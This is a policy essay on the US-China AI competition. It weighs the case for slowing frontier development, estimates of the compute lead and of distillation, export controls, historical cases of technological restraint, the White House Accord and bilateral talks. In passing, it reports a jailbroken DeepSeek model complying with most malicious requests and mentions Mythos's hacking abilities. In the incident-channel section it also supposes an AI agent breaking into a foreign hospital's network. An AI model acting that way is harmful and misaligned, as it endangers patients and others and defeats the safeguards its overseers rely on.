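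The article draws largely on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and two colleagues. In their account, technology executives bring the idea of a race to officials who already worry about China, and attach their own proposals to it.

Evidence that companies use this argument is much easier to find than evidence that it works. Responsible Statecraft reports some evidence from the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that when he brings up China, policymakers who had favoured regulation start saying that American companies need to succeed. This is his own account of his skill as a lobbyist, but politicians he persuaded would be unlikely to say so publicly.

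Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy. The article discloses this and still criticises those organisations' ideas. A self-interested claim can still be true.

### Whether "race" is the right word

Arbel and Tokson think the competition over AI isn't a race, since it has no finish line. The space race, to which the Action Plan compares it, had a clear winner once astronauts stood on the Moon. To show how knowledge spreads between competitors, Arbel and Tokson point out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly assembled teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

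They expect little lasting profit from being first either. AI has few network effects, so unlike a telephone network, it doesn't become much more useful to each customer as others join. They accept that AI able to improve itself could be an exception, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to give competitors time to catch up. The short stays at the top of Epoch AI's index and the rapid fall in prices mostly support this view, although many customers still pay extra for the best model.

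But a contest can be worth winning even if it never ends, just as a football club that tops its league every season earns more than its rivals. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on computing power, and estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much computing power as China. Leaked research would not narrow that gap.

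Besides stealth aircraft, Arbel and Tokson name extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest details on advanced chips, as a field where factories and skills that are hard to copy have preserved a lead for decades. Jet engines fit the same pattern, since China bought and studied Russian fighter engines for many years before it could build reliable ones. The atomic bomb fits less well, because it also needed huge factories, yet the American monopoly lasted only four years. It ended that quickly because the Soviet Union had spies and was willing to sacrifice almost anything to build its own bomb.

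AI belongs partly to each group. Its methods leak within months, but the best chips depend on lithography, one of the two technologies that Arbel and Tokson name as exceptions. They reply that OpenAI's o1 moved the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese developers can innovate. But the way American developers use their chips suggests that the contest still depends on them. o1's ability to reason came largely from post-training, the later stage in which a model practises particular tasks. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. The new method therefore gave companies with many chips another way to use them. A follower may still need far less computing to copy a result than the leader needed to find it, so an advantage in chips protects a lead in scale better than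 a lead in any one discovery.

Arbel and Tokson argue more convincingly that a valuable lead doesn't justify dropping ordinary regulation. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and a law makes it test every model for three weeks before release. If its researchers work on the next model during the tests, each release comes three weeks later than it otherwise would. The lead shrinks once, to a little over five months, and then stays there. Lawmakers can weigh the three-week delay against what the tests reveal, as they would for a new drug.

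Their warning that talk of a race can create one depends on how China reacts.

### What China is trying to do

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that Beijing puts long-term development first while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he says the story of a contest between the United States and China for world dominance was fiction from the start and in important respects still is, since a contest requires more than one side to want the prize. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

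China's public plans support him. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in AI Plus, the government's main AI policy. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a widely useful technology, such as electricity, than a superhuman mind. The government also hasn't taken central control of the country's scarce computing power, as it would probably need to do for a serious state project to build AGI.

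There is evidence on the other side too. In 2018 Xi Jinping ordered China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, though their companies have much less money than their American competitors. Chan, who told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI, also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. A five-year plan also wouldn't reveal a secret AGI project.

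It is also unclear how much of China's approach is a choice. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that the country's strategy of spreading AI through the economy suits its industry and data, while its chip shortage makes a bet on ever larger models unattractive. If the shortage is the main reason, China might start racing toward AGI once it had enough chips. But if the government cares more about factories and growth, extra chips would mostly go toward those goals. Evidence from a period of shortage can't show which explanation is right.

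*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Xi urged the world at a 2026 conference to "encourage open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing". A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be foolish to let its companies give away their best work. But openness is also a way to compete. About 70 percent of the derivative models (adaptations of existing ones) on Hugging Face are built on Chinese models, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. China competes with the United States in AI, but its government describes the goal as widespread use.

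### How "slow down" sounds in China

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to pace frontier AI development. He also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. Chinese commentators paid most attention to those requests. China Daily, a state newspaper, called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

Several experts agreed in the Global Times, another state newspaper. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicts that "no company will actually slow down" and says American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments haven't yet given them an overwhelming lead.

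Ma was wrong about what companies would do. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and it paused again days after the article appeared. But the motive the experts describe has some basis. Amodei wrote that the democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace. A Chinese developer would read that as a request to fall further behind so that Anthropic has time to be careful.

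Ma's view closely resembles one in Washington. In the same week, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium on AI development because America would lose its edge over China. Both men treat restraint by the other side as too unlikely to plan for. However, a state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, and scorn for Amodei's proposal doesn't mean that China ignores the dangers. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at Trivium China, says that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

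The Global Times article also boasts that China is closing the gap. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That may be true of superintelligence, but Chinese state media promote a less dramatic contest in which China is catching up.

### How far ahead would be far enough

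Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter controls would widen the lead and so make them more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Qian thinks the discomfort persists because people keep finding new signs that China is about to win. She examines six of them: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the popularity of open models and the spread of AI through the economy. She objects that China can't use its electricity for frontier AI without more advanced chips.

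Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People who worry about America losing talent point to prominent researchers who have left for China, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, but the figure shows that these few departures aren't part of a general exodus. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. However, the 87 percent figure leaves out researchers who trained in China and never left, and DeepSeek's success suggests that they are very capable.

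Developers in China and the United States do most of their early training on the same, mostly Western, internet, despite China's supposed advantage in data from its surveillance system and many internet users. This is because Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, apps such as WeChat block outside programs from collecting what people post, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Later training needs specialised data, and Qian finds that the Chinese industry supplying it is at a much earlier stage than the American one.

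She attributes the mistakes partly to a habit of reading Chinese policy documents as if the government had already achieved what it plans. Her standard is narrow, since she asks mainly whether each factor would let China overtake America at the frontier during a slowdown. China is behind at the frontier, so concern about whose models the rest of the world uses is a poor reason to reject a slowdown there, though a government may have good reasons for that concern. If every Chinese strength counts against a slowdown and nobody says how large a lead is enough, the lead can keep growing and the slowdown will never come. An administration that intended to slow down could state in advance how many months of lead it needs and which index it would use to measure them.

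### The warning from 2018

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the philosopher Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could crowd out patient discussion of how to make AI safe and beneficial, and could start a real race. They warned that a real race might lead developers to cut corners on safety or states to go to war, and that the winner might gain too much power.

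The evidence on whether race claims crowd out safety regulation is mixed. Opponents of California's safety-testing bill, SB 1047, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. But his stated reason was that the bill singled out large models regardless of how risky their uses were, and a year later he signed a milder law on frontier AI. In 2025 the industry cited competition with China to argue for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

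The claim can also make it harder for people in China to argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant at a meeting there said its opening line about global dominance made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety rules. Despite nearly a decade of such language, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI.

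Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that talk of an AI race could start one between countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in later work that China still isn't racing to AGI. If he is right, years of American speeches have failed to produce the race they feared. Chip controls are a stronger provocation than speeches, and they appear to have pushed China toward making its own chips, but self-reliance in chips is a different goal from superintelligence.

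Individual engineers may respond sooner than governments do. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, explained in a blog post why he keeps working on AI that he expects to match or surpass his programming skill within a year. He reasoned that other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave this fear as a reason for staying at DeepSeek. One post can't show what most Chinese researchers think, though readers' comments were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu wants to prevent Anthropic from being the only company with the best AI, much as Amodei wants to prevent the Chinese government from getting it first.

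## Whether restraint only lets someone else get there first

Liu Shengyu is almost certainly right that AI development would go on without him. This is nearly as true of a single company, since in Gan's model one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. When the United States as a whole holds back, the competitor that might get there first is China, but Chinese developers get part of their speed from American developers.

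### How far behind China would be on its own

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. A writer in ChinaTalk asks how big the gap would be if Chinese developers had no American models to follow, and calls their way of catching up drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling American models and copying their methods, Chinese developers can wait for training material to get cheaper. Suppose an American developer pays $10 million for a set of practice tasks, and a Chinese developer buys the same set for $1 million a few months later. Both can teach their models the same things, but the Chinese developer saves $9 million that it can spend on something else.

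The article takes its main estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months if all four count equally.

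IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that training on American models' outputs shortens Chinese developers' lag by about 6.5 months. That helps them about as much as quadrupling their chips would, a comparison 80,000 Hours also makes. They remain 6.5 months behind, close to the gap Epoch measured. The ChinaTalk author thinks drafting behind American labs helps a little more overall, since Chinese developers also benefit from spies, published research and cheap training material.

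In Vinge's argument, the speed of the "someone else" doesn't depend on whoever holds back. But if IFP is right, a Chinese developer would slow down some time after an American pause, once it had learned what it could from the existing American models.

### What a slowdown would cost the leader

If American developers gave up half of their computing, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead it produces would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If they gave up three-quarters, the lead would fall to 6.5 months. Chinese developers would then draw level if copying always gains them 6.5 months. If copying instead closes half of whatever gap exists, they would still be about three months behind. The second case seems more likely, because there is less to learn from a leader who is barely ahead.

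American developers would lose this amount of time only once if their computing power then grew as fast as before. A rule that stopped that growth would shrink their lead for as long as the rule lasted.

A complete stop would eventually let China catch up, but not necessarily in seven months. Epoch's figure measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time a follower needs to reach today's best model is different and harder to estimate. Judging by IFP's numbers, it may be between 7 and 13 months. Chinese developers would have no new American models to copy, but they would keep what they had already learned. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, warns that they lock in gains from each generation of American models they distill.

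ChinaTalk also considers a milder policy, under which companies keep building new models but test them for longer before release. It estimates that American developers now lead by about nine months in the laboratory and seven on the market, because their best models are unreleased for about two months. If they waited another six months before each release, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. The Chinese developers should still fall no further than about 13 months behind, because they could stay that close without American models to learn from. The American lead in the laboratory would therefore grow from nine months to as much as 13. But the best American model on sale would be eight months old, so the lead on the market would shrink from seven months to at most five.

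Longer tests would protect the public from badly behaved products, but developers could still race in private. They could use the unreleased models for research, and rivals would see less of their work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag of this kind makes an agreement to go slowly harder to keep.

The Trump administration has already imposed short delays. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to enforce export controls, and made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. In the autumn, 80,000 Hours still put Chinese models about six months behind. The delays were too short to test whether restraint lets a rival get ahead, but they clearly didn't give China the lead.

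Most safety laws would cost far less than any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that bills requiring the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model. Later rules, such as outside audits, might add another 1 percent. Together they would reduce an American computing advantage of 10 to 1 to 9.8 to 1, which is a delay of about three days if computing doubles every 3.25 months.

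### Where the estimate is weak

The strongest support for the estimate is the close match between IFP's calculation and Epoch's measurement, but that match depends on the United States having 16 times China's computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates only five times. At the same conversion rate, a fivefold advantage would by itself produce a lead of 7.5 months, leaving almost nothing for copying to explain. With Dan Wang's figure of seven times, copying would account for about two months.

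These estimates don't all measure the same thing. IFP compares the leading developers, while the AI Futures Project notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. A government that gave most of its country's chips to one project could therefore develop AI much faster than the country's developers do now. China hasn't done this, but it might if an American pause looked like a chance to get ahead.

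How many months of lead a computing advantage provides is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a doubling would provide a lead of 3.6 to 7.2 months. At the top of that range, giving up half of their computing would set American developers back more than twice as long as IFP's numbers imply.

An average also hides differences between skills. In the copying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, the Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding. Anthropic later reported an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent. The gap may therefore be smallest in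 programming, the skill that would help most in building the next AI.

American developers are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But Chinese developers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and they can buy access from resellers. They can also learn just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

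If the new defences against copying work, the American lead should grow, which would strengthen the argument that America has time to spare. But the defences would also weaken the argument that an American pause would slow China down too, because China would depend less on American progress.

The Chinese government might choose to hold back too. In June, Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted that China would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi Jinping would then license such a model, lock it down or let the company release it. Mythos's hacking abilities led the White House to start approving frontier models before release, and a Chinese model with the same abilities could threaten Chinese networks as much as American ones.

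### Anthropic's case for a bigger lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States should widen its lead before anything else. It describes two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind while Beijing puts them to use faster at home and sells them cheaply abroad.

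Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would use leading AI for repression and war. It also argues that a close race is bad for safety everywhere, because companies would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, it notes that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the American government tested models using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

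IFP's numbers support the lower end of Anthropic's range. If the follower copies nothing, a 12-month lead requires about 13 times the follower's computing power, and a 24-month lead requires about 170 times. Anthropic predicts that computing power will become more valuable as AI takes over research, which could make up the difference.

Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, accuses Anthropic of stating beliefs as facts in the paper and ignoring evidence against them, in a ChinAI newsletter titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want weaker Chinese competitors. But its safety argument has a bigger problem, because a lead over China doesn't relieve the pressure from OpenAI and Google. If American developers keep overtaking one another every few weeks, none of them can use a two-year national lead to work on safety unless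 the others do the same.

### Export controls

Vinge assumed that a ban binds only those who obey it. Export controls, by contrast, are meant to slow a rival that hasn't agreed to a ban, by withholding an input it can't make itself. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. The United States has also restricted the best finished chips since 2022, and the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024.

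According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese developers narrow the gap by buying American chips legally, smuggling them and renting them abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. By the end of 2027, American chips are likely to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

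Enforcement of chip export controls can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Astral Codex Ten cites IFP projections, made before 2026, of how much computing each country would add that year. The last column of the table converts the ratios between countries into months, at 3.25 months per doubling, and assumes that the ratio for new computing also applies to total computing.

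| American policy | New American computing for each unit of new Chinese computing | Lead from computing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop smuggling | 31 | 16 months |
| Let smuggling continue | 10 | 11 months |
| Also sell China advanced chips | About 2 | 3 months |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is more than a hundred times the three-day delay that safety laws might cause. A politician who opposes those laws out of fear of China, but wants to sell China advanced chips, has their priorities backwards.

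On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese developers' renting of computing abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The list does not include Norway, where ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips. If the rule halved Chinese developers' total computing, the American lead would grow by about three months, but it is too early to tell how much the rule will achieve.

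The main argument against the controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) also describes this incentive. Anthropic replies that China began this effort years before the controls and has made little progress on the hardest parts. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China's behaviour partly supports this reply. The United States allows sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it, which suggests it would pursue self-reliance even if Washington sold more.

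Controls on distillation are harder to justify to other countries. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that the American companies treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an article from Fudan University, calls the practice a widely accepted industry technique.

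### Technologies that countries gave up

Chip controls are unusual because they give one side a way to force the other to comply. Bans normally have to last without one, yet several countries have still held back from technologies that others could have pursued.

In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner because of its cost, noise and pollution. Supporters had warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, and the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144. Only the British and French national airlines flew Concorde commercially for long, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing made its money from the slower 747.

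President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were cheating too.

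Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No government has taken up the method, though a few American startups have begun research toward it.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 agreeing to build almost no defences against long-range missiles. A country that could shoot down its rival's missiles might have been able to attack without fear of retaliation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

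| Technology | Advantage from going ahead | Who could go ahead | Could rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Prestige and hoped-for sales | A few rich countries | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Small for a state with nuclear weapons | Any state with good laboratories | Hardly |
| Heritable gene editing | Possibly large, but decades away | Many clinics | Not before someone talks |
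| Missile defence | Very large if it worked | Two superpowers | Yes, from space |

In the first three cases, someone else did go ahead, as Vinge predicted. But none of them gained much, and the countries that abstained lost very little. Missile defence is the best test of his argument, because both sides wanted the advantage and each feared that the other would get it. Restraint lasted 30 years, partly because large radars are hard to hide and take years to build. The defences' enormous cost and doubts about whether they would work also made them easier to give up.

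Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people routinely leave valuable technologies alone. She finds human genetic modification especially striking, because countries have barely pursued it even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Reproductive cloning is similar. Scientists have cloned sheep and monkeys, but nobody has shown that they cloned a person.

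One objection is that AI offers a larger and quicker advantage than the technologies in these historical cases. A government that edited embryos for intelligence would wait at least 20 years for the first of those children to graduate, whereas a developer can earn billions from a new model within months. Countries tend to give up technologies that turn out to have little value, so few of the cases involve anything as attractive as AI. They show that restraint sometimes works, but not that it would survive an incentive this strong.

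AI is harder for rivals to detect than radars but easier to detect than biological weapons. A satellite can find a large data center, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions.

### Attempts to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories are asking for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

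The letter does not by itself change the rewards of being first or the downsides of going fast. It could help mainly through verification, because a developer or country will be more willing to slow down if it can check that its rivals have done so too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no developer can risk slowing down alone.

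Sponsors of state AI safety laws went further in a September letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately and keep to it until safety work had overtaken capabilities. The agreement would reduce what a developer could gain from speed, as long as everyone kept to it. It might also invite an antitrust case, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product.

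Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer, that the industry coordinate its speed, and that governments then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would help American developers know more about each other, but they would do less to reassure Beijing, which has little reason to trust inspectors Anthropic chose.

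Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. This assumes that each month of pause shortens the lead by a month, so a six-month pause would reduce a seven-month lead to one month. If Chinese developers slow down when they have less to copy, the lead would shrink more slowly, and American companies could pause for longer than he allows. But his limit could also allow too long a pause if the lead is smaller than estimated. A company might discover this only after pausing for six months, when it couldn't get the time back.

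He also wants tighter chip controls, which would increase the time available for pacing. But the controls wouldn't make speed less attractive to American developers, who could use the extra months to race one another. A bigger lead would result in an American slowdown only if the developers also coordinated as he proposed, or if a law required it.

### The White House Accord

The Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results. Trump called the Accord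 "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

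Good audits could make moving fast slightly less attractive, because a developer would have to fix what the auditors found, but they don't change the reward for getting there first. They would help rivals verify each other's conduct only if someone outside the company saw the results, and the Accord sends the reports to the company's own board. Chinese developers haven't signed the Accord, so it changes nothing for them.

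### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

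In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, explains that before a warning channel could work, the US and Chinese governments would each have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. An AI agent that broke into a foreign hospital's network would presumably count, but one that tried and failed might not. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

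US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help a future agreement, since neither country could verify that a model was safe without some agreement on how to measure safety. It is unclear whether the formal talks that both governments had promised for November took place.

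After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The military understanding would be very hard to verify. If an officer has ten seconds to approve each target, a human is involved, but a foreign observer can't tell whether the officer could have refused.

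So far, the dialogue may help each government interpret an accident correctly, which could prevent a war that neither wants. But it does not limit how fast either country develops AI or reduce the rewards of getting there first. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers needed to keep their lead. Trump told the summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

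Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two countries may not be able to achieve much more than they did in September. In his view, America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to settle. The chip rule of 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, is consistent with his view. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027.
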